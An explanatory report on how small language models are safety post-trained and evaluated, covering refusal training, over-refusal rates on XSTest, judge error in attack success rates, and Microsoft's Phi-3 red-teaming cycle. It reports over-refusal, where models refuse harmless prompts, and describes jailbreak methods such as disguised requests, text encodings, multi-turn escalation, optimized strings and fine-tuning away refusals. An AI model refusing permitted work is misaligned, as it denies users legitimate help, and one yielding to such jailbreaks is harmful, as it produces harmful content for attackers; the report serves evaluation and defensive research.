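# Safety Post-Training of Small Language Models and Whether It Holds as Models Shrink

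## Small language models and safety post-training

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), selects one, appends it and repeats the process. The numbers it uses to compute these probabilities are its parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, and a finished model is essentially a large file of them. A small language model has roughly 100 million to 5 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a cheap server. The largest models have hundreds of billions.

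Safety post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. It comes after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. For a small model, it is often the only safeguard against harmful answers.

### How small is small

A survey by Lu and colleagues defines small language models as those with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used this range to choose the 59 models they tested in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building a model into a mobile word game, gives 3 billion as the usual upper limit, and *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) sets it at 4 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model small if it runs on consumer hardware or a mobile device, and sets no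 parameter limit.

These definitions all depend on memory. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up about N × b / 8 bytes. At 8 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 GB, far more than a consumer device has, so *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) put the practical ceiling at around 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits, a 1.7-billion-parameter model fits in about 1 GB, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), and the 300-million-parameter model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) takes up 173 MB on an iPad.

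Counting a model's parameters is no longer simple. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token, so they use far fewer parameters per token than they store. OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B stores 15 billion parameters and uses 2.77 billion per token (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes a model that stores 24 billion and uses 2 billion, the largest in an on-device family that starts at 230 million. Apple keeps the 20 billion parameters of its larger on-device model in flash storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion of them into working memory, depending on the request. Google DeepMind counts "effective" parameters for the two smallest Gemma 4 models, leaving out large lookup tables.

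The table lists compact models current in late 2026, with both counts.

| Model | Developer | Parameters at work at one time | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| AFM 3 Core | Apple | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 4.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google DeepMind | 2.3 billion | 5.1 billion |
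| Gemma 4 E4B | Google DeepMind | 4.5 billion | 8 billion |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | OpenBMB | 2.77 billion | 15 billion |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple | 1 to 4 billion | 20 billion |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Liquid AI | 2 billion | 24 billion |

Older models are still used alongside these, including Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and the sub-billion-parameter Qwen3 0.6B, SmolLM2 360M and Gemma 3 270M.

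It is unclear whether safety depends more on how many parameters a model uses for each token or on how many it stores. Using fewer parameters reduces the computation per token, which may limit how reliably a model can recognize a disguised harmful request. The number stored limits how much knowledge the model can hold, including harmful knowledge. A finding about a dense model that uses all of its 3 billion parameters for every token may therefore not apply to a model that stores 20 billion and uses 3 billion.

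### Why developers build them

Cost is one reason. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that running a model on the user's own device saves the provider the cost of computation. This also makes heavier use affordable. Liquid AI, for example, advertises LFM3-1.7B for running dozens of agents continuously in the background, which would be expensive if users paid for each token.

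Running a model locally also saves time, because the answer doesn't have to travel over a network. Google measured Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.58 GB file, at 52 tokens a second on a Samsung S26 Ultra phone, which is faster than most people read, and at 8 a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card. Local models can also work offline. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) lists trip planning and smart-home control among the things a Pixel 10 can now do without a connection.

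Running a small model on a phone also partly protects privacy, because the model can summarize someone's messages without sending them anywhere. But *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that an app can still log what the user types or send it to the app's maker, and that anyone who gets hold of the disk can read what is on it.

### What local use means for safety

A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen prompts before the model receives them, screen answers before users see them, keep records, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse it. It loses most of these safeguards when the model runs offline on someone else's machine. Wang and colleagues point out that calls to a cloud service leave a trace while local use is much harder to track, and that phones and similar devices lack the resources for heavy content filters. On a phone, a guard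 model, which is a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers, has to share memory and computing time with the model it protects.

Some small models do come with filters. Apple builds its on-device models into its own operating systems and pairs its foundation models with guardrail models for particular languages. Filters are missing mainly from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so whoever builds the app decides whether to add one. Google DeepMind tested the safety of Gemma 4 without filters, which is the right condition for a model that many people will run without them. It encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their product, though not all of them will.

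Open weights also spread widely. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma models had passed one billion downloads by August 2026. That figure covers the whole family and counts downloads rather than users, but it indicates the scale. If a developer finds a fault after release, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall or fix the copies people already have. Those people can also modify their copies. Liquid AI says a single graphics processor is enough to fine-tune LFM3-1.7B (train it further on new data), and nothing in that process requires the new owner to preserve the model's refusals.

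Teaching such a model to refuse is still useful because most people use the model in an app as it came. A teenager in distress or a customer of a small company's chatbot encounters only its default behavior. A determined person can avoid the refusals by starting from the base models that Google DeepMind and Liquid AI also publish, which have had no safety post-training.

A related objection, that small models know too little to be dangerous, is stronger for weapons than for other harms. Liquid AI itself says that larger models keep their lead in knowledge, among other areas. But encouraging suicide, harassing someone or writing hate speech, all of which Google DeepMind tests for, takes fluency and hardly any expertise.

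### From pretraining to release

Pretraining produces a base model. The developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Liquid AI used 22 trillion tokens for LFM3-1.7B, with the last 3.5 trillion drawn from a curated, higher-quality selection. Developers also do some safety work at this stage through their choice of data. For example, Google DeepMind filtered child sexual abuse material and certain personal information out of the Gemma 4 training set. But a base model only continues text. When given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions in the same style, and it has no particular tendency to decline anything.

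Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into something one can talk to. The developer collects requests, each with an example of a good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. If x is the request and y the example answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The sum is small when the model finds the example answer likely. For safety, some of the requests are harmful and the example answer is a refusal. Others merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and come with a helpful answer, so that the model does not learn to refuse at the sight of a word.

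Preference training follows. Its data contain pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, instead of single good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to these choices and trains the language model to score well with it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model. The data can mark a careful refusal as better than a harmful answer, or a helpful answer as better than a needless refusal. Not all reinforcement learning at this stage concerns safety or preferences. Liquid AI, for example, describes reinforcement learning after SFT that covers mathematics, code and database queries, among other things.

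Developers usually combine safety training with the rest of post-training. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft's report on a family of models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, describes mixing safety examples with ordinary ones during both SFT and DPO. Microsoft ran quality and safety tests on every checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) and gave the promising ones to a separate red team, which deliberately attacked the model to find harmful behavior. Microsoft then turned the team's findings into new training data and repeated the process.

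After the last training run, developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Apple quantized its 2026 models using a method that prepares the weights for lower precision during training. Lacombe and Sanseviero (2026) announced versions of Gemma 4 made in a similar way for phones and laptops in *Gemma 4 QAT models*. The quantized model on a user's phone may therefore differ from the one that went through safety testing, unless somebody tested it again.

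### Refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. It can be a single sentence, or it can include an explanation and an alternative, such as a crisis line number. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and no separate mechanism blocks a harmful answer. Training makes refusals very probable after certain kinds of requests, but the weights may still contain everything needed to produce a harmful answer.

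A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. It exploits the fact that the refusals a model learns depend on the requests in its training data. Someone who rewords or disguises a request, or surrounds it with other text, may make it different enough from those requests that the model is no longer likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues separate attackers who can only read a model's answers from those who can also see the probabilities behind each token and those who have full access to the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model has full access and can test attacks on it for as long as they like without being noticed.

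A direct request asks a harmful question plainly, while a jailbreak tries to get around a model's refusal, for example by disguising the question. The distinction matters for small models because the two failures suggest different faults. If a model answers a direct request, its safety post-training was probably missing or did not work. If it refuses the plain question but answers the disguised one, it has learned to refuse only over a narrow range. Researchers report both failures as an attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that a judge marks as answered harmfully, so the same rate can reflect either fault. A model can also wrongly refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

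### Three ways to arrive at a smaller system

People who ask whether safety "transfers" to smaller systems may have any of three procedures in mind.

A developer can give a smaller model the same safety training as a larger one. Microsoft put all three sizes of Phi-3 through several rounds of the same cycle of safety training and testing. The smallest had to learn from the examples, starting from its own pretraining, and inherited nothing from the largest. A developer can't be sure in advance that a smaller model will learn as much. With less capacity, it might pick up the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. But refusing a plainly harmful request is not difficult, and a small model may do it well.

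In distillation, a smaller student model trains on the outputs of a larger teacher. The simplest form keeps the SFT formula and uses answers y written by the teacher. In a fuller form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The student can only copy behavior that shows up in the data. A developer who wants a small model that is good at mathematics will collect the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, which even a careful teacher has no reason to refuse. The student could then gain much of the teacher's skill without learning to refuse harmful requests, whatever the student's size.

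Compression takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and reduces the memory or computing power it needs, either by quantization or by pruning, which removes some of the weights. The worry is that the refusals are more fragile than the abilities people check after compressing a model. The compression may be done by the developer or by somebody else. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes an extreme case in which PrismML compressed Qwen3.6 27B from about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight to 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone. The compressed model still has 27 billion parameters, so it is not a small language model by the usual count. PrismML did not train the original model, so the company that changed the weights is not the one that did the safety work.

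These procedures can fail because of too little capacity, the wrong data or damage to the weights. These causes are unrelated, so a good result for one procedure is little evidence about the others. The remedies also differ, since adding refusals to the teacher's data would help a distilled student but do nothing for a model that stopped refusing because its weights were rounded.

A single phone model may have gone through all of these steps. Even Phi-3's safety training involved a little distillation, because Microsoft had GPT-4, a much larger model, rewrite some of the answers in the safety data. When such a model gives a harmful answer, researchers can't tell from the answer alone which step was at fault. They need comparisons that change one thing at a time, such as the same recipe at two sizes, the same student model trained with and without refusals in the teacher's data, or the same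 weights before and after quantization.

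## Measuring the safety of a small model

Researchers measure a model's safety by running it on a fixed list of prompts and counting the answers of a particular kind. The result depends on which prompts are chosen, how many there are, and who or what labels the answers. With a small model, it also depends on whether the model understood the prompts.

### Attack success rate and defect rate

The most common measure is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful attempts that a judge marks as getting a harmful answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 66 used ASR.

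This definition leaves open what counts as one attempt. Wang and colleagues put 70 harmful questions to each model, five from each of 14 categories. They collect and label one answer to each plain question. When an attack uses several fixed wordings of the same question, they average the results over the wordings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) describes a looser convention, in which an attack succeeds if the judge flags any of the resulting answers. One such attack, best-of-N, may sample up to 10,000 answers per question.

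Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works is realistic for an attacker who has downloaded the model and can retry all day. The average success rate across attempts better reflects what an ordinary user will encounter. Counting any success also makes the judge's false alarms matter more. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

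ASR also counts harm as either present or absent. For Phi-3, Microsoft used a graded measure. A large model such as GPT-4 simulates a hostile user over several turns, and GPT-4 then scores the severity of each answer from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The defect rate DR-x is the percentage of samples with a severity of x or more. DR-3, for example, leaves out the milder harms scored 1 or 2, which DR-1 includes.

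In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini has a defect rate of 12.3% when the simulated user tries to jailbreak it and 0.7% when the user asks it to produce harmful content. The first rate counts responses with a severity score of at least 1 (DR-1), while the second counts only those scoring at least 3 (DR-3), so some of the gap may come from the different cutoffs.

### Refusing the right requests

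A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. To catch this, researchers also test models on harmless prompts, often with XSTest, a public benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Microsoft computes two rates from it:

- inappropriate prompt refusal rate = unsafe prompts refused / 200 (higher is better)
- valid prompt refusal rate = safe prompts refused / 250 (lower is better)

The valid prompt refusal rate measures over-refusal. The table converts Microsoft's published rates for Phi-3 and four other models back into counts. Its last column is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the over-refusal rate.

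| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 150 | 58 | 52 |
| Phi-3-small 7B | 193 | 66 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 | 74 |
| Llama-3 8B | 163 | 6 | 79 |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 158 | 31 | 67 |

Neither the refusal rate on unsafe prompts nor the rate on safe prompts is very useful alone. Phi-2 has the best over-refusal score in the table, with one needless refusal, but only because it hardly refuses anything. Phi-3-small has the best score on unsafe prompts but also refuses more than a quarter of the safe ones. The difference between the two rates is more informative, since a model that refused everything, or refused at random, would score about zero. However, it counts refusing a safe prompt and answering an unsafe one as equally bad,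 which may not suit every product.

Microsoft observes that models which refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But in the table, Llama-3 8B refused 13 more harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini and 52 fewer harmless ones.

Later studies disagree about how strongly safety is linked to over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models that give instructions to a care robot and found no correlation between violation rate and over-refusal (−0.099). The harmless prompts may explain the disagreement. SSP-Bench uses questions close to the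 boundary of what a model should refuse, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake, while the robot study uses ordinary benign instructions.

Over-refusal scores depend heavily on the prompts used. XSTest scores barely correlated with scores on the newer over-refusal test in *SSP-Bench*, so a model that does well on XSTest may still refuse too many harmless prompts on other tests.

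A model that rarely refuses unsafe prompts may still give few seriously harmful answers. Phi-2 refused only 3 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, but its DR-3 for producing harmful content in Microsoft's simulated conversations was 2.9%. The tests use different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many of Phi-2's answers to unsafe prompts do little harm.

### How judges work

Few research teams can read every answer, so most use an automatic judge. The simplest is keyword matching, which searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This takes little compute but works badly on small models. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 small models and noticed that some answers had nothing to do with the prompt. Keyword matching counted these answers as successful attacks because they contained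 no refusal phrase, which inflated the attack success rate. The team switched to Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text.

Classifiers like this one learn from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues used another, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the HarmBench benchmark. A classifier reflects its developers' idea of harm and may miss a type of harm that its training categories leave out.

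Researchers can also have a large general model, such as GPT-4o, grade each answer against a written rubric. This is more flexible, since changing the standard only requires changing the rubric. But the grading model may refuse to process harmful text. In a pilot for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked.

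A classifier that only detects harm can't measure over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier such as Llama Guard 3 correctly labels the refusal of a harmless prompt "safe", even though the model should have answered. The study used Llama Guard 3 to measure attack success rate (ASR) and keyword matching to measure over-refusal.

Small choices in evaluation code can also affect safety scores. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to refuse and when to help, used the WildGuard classifier to detect refusals on XSTest. Its evaluation code counts any output it cannot parse as "not a refusal", which can only lower the measured over-refusal rate.

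### How often judges are wrong

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Each model had answered 520 harmful requests under an attack that appends an optimized string of text to each request. One of the researchers labelled all the answers by hand and found 48 harmful ones, or 4.6%. The table gives the results for the four judges whose misses and false alarms the paper reports.

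| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged (of 992) | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation, a classifier that OpenAI offers to developers, comes fairly close to the true attack success rate (ASR) even though it missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers, because its false alarms nearly cancel out its misses. It scores the answer without the request, and it flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. An accurate ASR is therefore weak evidence that a judge correctly identifies harmful answers.

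The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Under the human labels, the two models had similar rates, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. GPT-4o, with a rubric that defined harm and required a yes-or-no verdict, matched the human labels most closely.

Most answers are easy to judge. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them harmless, while the other 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful answers. This helps to explain why Schwinn and colleagues found four trained judges only slightly more accurate than chance when compared with 6,642 human labels. The labelled answers came from models that included the small Gemma-3-1B.

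The team had people label only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with that judge on just 1,437, or 22%. The near-random accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases and would understate accuracy on a full set of answers. It still makes the attack success rate (ASR) less reliable, because the flagged answers make up its numerator. When the team corrected for false alarms, best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least successful in one comparison. Using several judges didn't solve the problem because they often agreed on the wrong label.

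### What counts as a successful attack

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm, so a better judge would not remove it. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging an answer by compliance, meaning that the model did what the request asked, and by consequence, meaning that the answer could plausibly hurt someone. An absurd fake-news story about pirates complies with a request for fake news but would fool nobody. In their own labeling, they choose the standard according to the stakes. For weapons or hacking, they count an answer that sets out steps as harmful even if the steps would not work, but they count fake news as harmful only if it is believable.

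Schwinn and colleagues judged harm by compliance throughout, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. This choice matters more for small models, which are more likely to agree to a harmful request and then produce something useless. A developer checking whether safety training worked will care about compliance, because the model should have refused, while someone estimating the danger to the public will care more about consequence.

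When a judge grades answers on a scale, researchers also have to decide which scores count as a successful attack. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, one GPT-4o judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Using the same scores, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low ASR. Wang and colleagues cite 93.19% agreement with human labels for the HarmBench classifier, an error rate of about 7%. Suppose a judge mislabels 7% of harmful answers and 7% of harmless ones, and a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. On average, the judge catches 46.5 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 66.5 of the 950 harmless ones. The measured ASR is 11.3%, more than twice the true 5%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless.

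Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If θ is the true rate, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it passes (its specificity), the measured rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

When q₁ and q₀ are both 0.93, a true rate of 20% is measured as 24.2%, while a true rate of 50% is unchanged. The distortion is worst for the safest models. If one model answers harmfully 20% of the time and another 5%, the first model's measured rate is only about twice the second's, although its true rate is four times as high.

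However, a reader who knows only that a judge agrees with people 93% of the time can't tell whether a low ASR overstates or understates the true rate. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier caught 56% of the harmful answers and passed 99.4% of the harmless ones. With those values, a true rate of 5% would be measured as 3.4%.

Researchers can estimate q₁ and q₀ by having people label a sample of the answers, and then solve the formula for the true rate:

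θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.113 − 0.07) / 0.86, which is again 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test and the labelled sample. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. To show that a model fails less than 5% of the time, a developer using the judge in the example would compare the measured rate with 11.3%.

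The correction becomes unstable when the judge is inaccurate, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. If this denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate.

A judge's accuracy can also vary with the model that wrote the answers. Fiedler had Mistral Large, a big general model, mark biology answers as right or wrong. The correction's denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models with error rates measured on one of them can reverse their ranking. The experiment tested judgments of correctness rather than harm, but the same risk applies to safety. Schwinn and colleagues found smaller models' answers slightly harder to judge. Error rates measured on a large model's fluent text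 may therefore not hold for a small model's muddled text, so the labelled sample should come from the small model itself.

### Refusal or failure to understand

Attack success rate (ASR) counts a harmless answer as safe whether the model recognized a harmful request and declined it or lost track of the request and wrote something irrelevant. Even a perfect judge of harm would not fix this problem, which is especially serious for small models. A model that is safe only because it misunderstands requests may stop being safe when its developer improves it or when a user phrases the request more simply.

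Wang and colleagues found that MobiLlama-0.5B answered 37 of 70 harmful questions when asked plainly, but only 1 under an attack that builds up to the request over several turns. The attack result alone would make the model look very safe. The researchers suspected that the model could not follow the conversation, so they had another model score how relevant each answer was to the attacker's goal, from 1 to 3. The model families that seemed most resistant to complicated attacks gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers fell the most between plain questions and attacks.

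The same study also scores the quality of answers. Repetition rate is the share of three-word sequences in an answer that are repeats. Fluency has three measures:

- perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model
- reading ease, from the length of sentences and words
- coherence, or how similar in meaning each sentence is to the next

The fluency scores make sense only alongside the repetition rate, because a model that writes the same sentence ten times has low perplexity and excellent coherence. Dolly, one of the older families in the study, had a repetition rate of 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for two larger models of 12 and 14 billion parameters.

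Wang and colleagues also compute repetition and fluency only for answers that the judge marked as harmful. These scores help show whether a successful attack produced anything usable, and so whether it could have consequences. Of the study's scores, only relevance helps explain why a harmless answer was harmless, and it does so indirectly, since a brief refusal might also score low.

Reading the harmless answers is more direct. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests along with a web page that would help fulfil them. They then used a model to sort the harmless answers from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters when these had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% of those answers were genuine refusals, and 51.5% either blamed language difficulties or were generic, confused or incoherent.

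The results for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the four, show how misleading the harm rate can be. The model opened the page for 64% of harmful requests in English and 98% in Swahili, so it was less cautious in Swahili. Yet the share of harmful answers after opening the page fell from 40% in English to 11% in Swahili. In the four commercial models the team tested, which understand other languages better, the average share of harmful answers rose outside English.

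Some researchers now build the distinction into their scoring. The rubric in *AfriGuard* has a separate label, not counted as safe, for answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent, irrelevant or incomplete. A different paper also titled *Safety for Whom?* (2026), about assistants that take in sound and images from the user's point of view, records both whether the model refused and whether it understood the danger. Refusals and answers can then each be sorted by whether the model understood the danger. More safety examples might help a model that understands the danger and answers anyway, while a model that misses the danger may need better comprehension first.

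Researchers can also estimate a model's safety from its activations, the numbers that its layers compute, before it answers. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the activations of a model with good safety training as it reads harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a "refusal direction". *RAS* then measures how closely a related model's activations follow that direction on harmful prompts, and uses a few models with known ASRs to convert the result to a score from 0 to 100. Across 18 variants of three models, one of them the small Gemma-3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with 100 × (1 − ASR).

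The method doesn't generate answers from the model under test, so an irrelevant answer can't be counted as a refusal. It took under four minutes for one Gemma variant, compared with an hour and three quarters for the usual procedure. But the direction may partly reflect whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse it. The score also doesn't match ASR perfectly. One Gemma variant followed the direction less closely than Google's official release but had a lower ASR, 7.6% against 23.0%. Huang and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which variants need a full test, not to replace ASR.

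### How many questions are enough

A test list is a sample of all the harmful requests people might make, and a short list gives an imprecise rate. Wang and colleagues' direct test of MiniCPM-2B-sft, a model with 2.4 billion parameters, produced 13 harmful answers to 70 questions, or 18.6%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which here is 9.1 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. If a second model gave 21 harmful answers, or 30%, the gap of 11 points would be within the range of chance, because the margin on a difference between two such rates is about 14 points. Comparing the models question by question can narrow this, since both answered the same list.

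Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, so reducing it from 9.1 points to about 4.6 would take 280. Repeating the same questions helps little, because it averages out randomness in the answers but adds no new requests. Results for single categories are even less precise. With five questions per category, Wang and colleagues' 95% intervals averaged 26.5 points wide, even after they pooled all the models and attacks, so they compare only the most and least vulnerable categories.

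The XSTest counts should be read with the same caution. Llama-3 8B refused 163 unsafe prompts and Phi-3-mini refused 150, a gap of 6.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8, so the two models may be equally good at refusing harmful requests. The gap in over-refusal, 58 safe prompts against 6, is 20.8 points with a margin of error below 6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

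Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 70 questions, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 4%, or one in every 24 such requests.

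## Red-teaming a small model and repairing what it finds

A benchmark misses faults that its prompts don't test for. Red teams look for these faults by attacking the model, by hand or with software.

Microsoft called its cycle of safety training and red-teaming for Phi-3 "break-fix". According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), a red team repeatedly examined the smallest model, Phi-3-mini. For the two larger models, Microsoft used the same datasets with slightly more samples.

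### The five stages

The cycle starts with data curation. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes how Microsoft took public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, had GPT-4 write new answers to some prompts, and reworded other prompts as instructions. Microsoft also wrote its own examples to address faults the red team had reported. This stage produces data for both SFT and DPO, and Microsoft put its own examples into whichever form worked better.

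During safety post-training, Microsoft tried different mixtures of data, so this stage produces several versions of the model.

Microsoft then used benchmarks to pick the best versions as release candidates. The benchmarks were the simulated hostile conversations, XSTest, and tests of whether a model can recognize hateful or immoral text. Microsoft alternated between training and benchmarking several times before it gave a candidate to the red team. This makes sense because software can rerun a benchmark with little effort, while a red team's time is scarce.

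The red team, which worked independently of the people who did the safety training, reported the harmful content it could get from the candidate models. Its harm categories included phishing, hate speech and false claims about current events. It took them from a company-wide standard rather than from the training data, so it could find kinds of harm that the data had missed.

In the last stage, Microsoft identified weaknesses from the benchmark results and the red team's findings, then used those weaknesses to decide what data to add in the next round.

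### The red team's adversaries

The red team imitated two kinds of adversary. The low-skilled adversary is an ordinary chatbot user who directly asks for harmful content. The intermediate adversary tries to get around the model's refusals with methods that are easy to find. Both kinds used single prompts as well as longer conversations.

| Adversary | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Direct requests in English | GPT-4 plays the user and asks for harmful content |
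| Intermediate | The same requests, disguised with common text encodings or publicly known jailbreaks | A person escalates gradually from harmless-looking requests |

The team automated much of this work with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit. PyRIT can generate prompts, disguise them, run conversations with an attacking model and score the answers. Team members checked the scores by hand and corrected mistakes. They also held the intermediate adversary's conversations themselves.

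People can also notice problems that a harm score misses. Microsoft's red team asked whether users might feel uncomfortable or trust dangerous advice, and the answers helped determine what to train next.

The grid leaves out skilled attackers who use the model's weights, which is a serious omission for an open model. Microsoft went a little further with Phi-4, a later 14-billion-parameter model. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team spent two weeks on the model and found several risky behaviors, which Microsoft addressed with further safety training. The team also used an optimization method to compute strings of text that break Phi-3-medium's refusals, and these did not work on Phi-4. But the strings were computed for a different model, and someone with Phi-4's weights could compute new ones for Phi-4 itself.

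### What the 75% reduction means

After several rounds, Microsoft tested the Phi-3 models with and without the safety training on a set of the red team's prompts. The safety-trained models produced 75% less harmful content on average.

This figure doesn't measure how well the models resist attacks that the red team did not think of. The red team's findings also went into the training data, so some of the test prompts may closely resemble examples the models had trained on. Microsoft does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from the training data. If it didn't, part of the reduction only reflects the models learning to refuse those particular requests. A second red team with no part in the training could have tested this better.

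The figure also doesn't measure how much the repetition contributed. Microsoft writes that the cycle fixed many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can, which is plausible because each round targets faults that remain after the previous one. But the 75% compares the final models with models that had no safety training, so it includes whatever the first round achieved. To isolate the effect of repetition, Microsoft would need to train another model once, on a similar amount of safety data that did not draw on the red team's findings.

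Users also can't work out from a 75% reduction how often the model will give them harmful answers. Drops from 40% to 10% and from 4% to 1% are both 75% reductions. Microsoft notes that the percentages in its comparison are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers.

### Testing in other languages

The red team tested Phi-3 only in English, because Microsoft had not trained the models on curated data in other languages. This changed in August 2024 with Phi-3.5, which Microsoft designed to handle more languages. Fluent speakers tested one of the new models by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They translated the same harmful requests into each language, added well-known jailbreaks to requests the model usually refused, and tried role-play over several turns.

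The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct harmful requests and resisted the common jailbreaks. It refused requests in English slightly more often, but the team found no significant difference between languages in how much harmful content it produced. It often replied with a refusal in English even when the request was in another language, which could confuse a user who doesn't read English.

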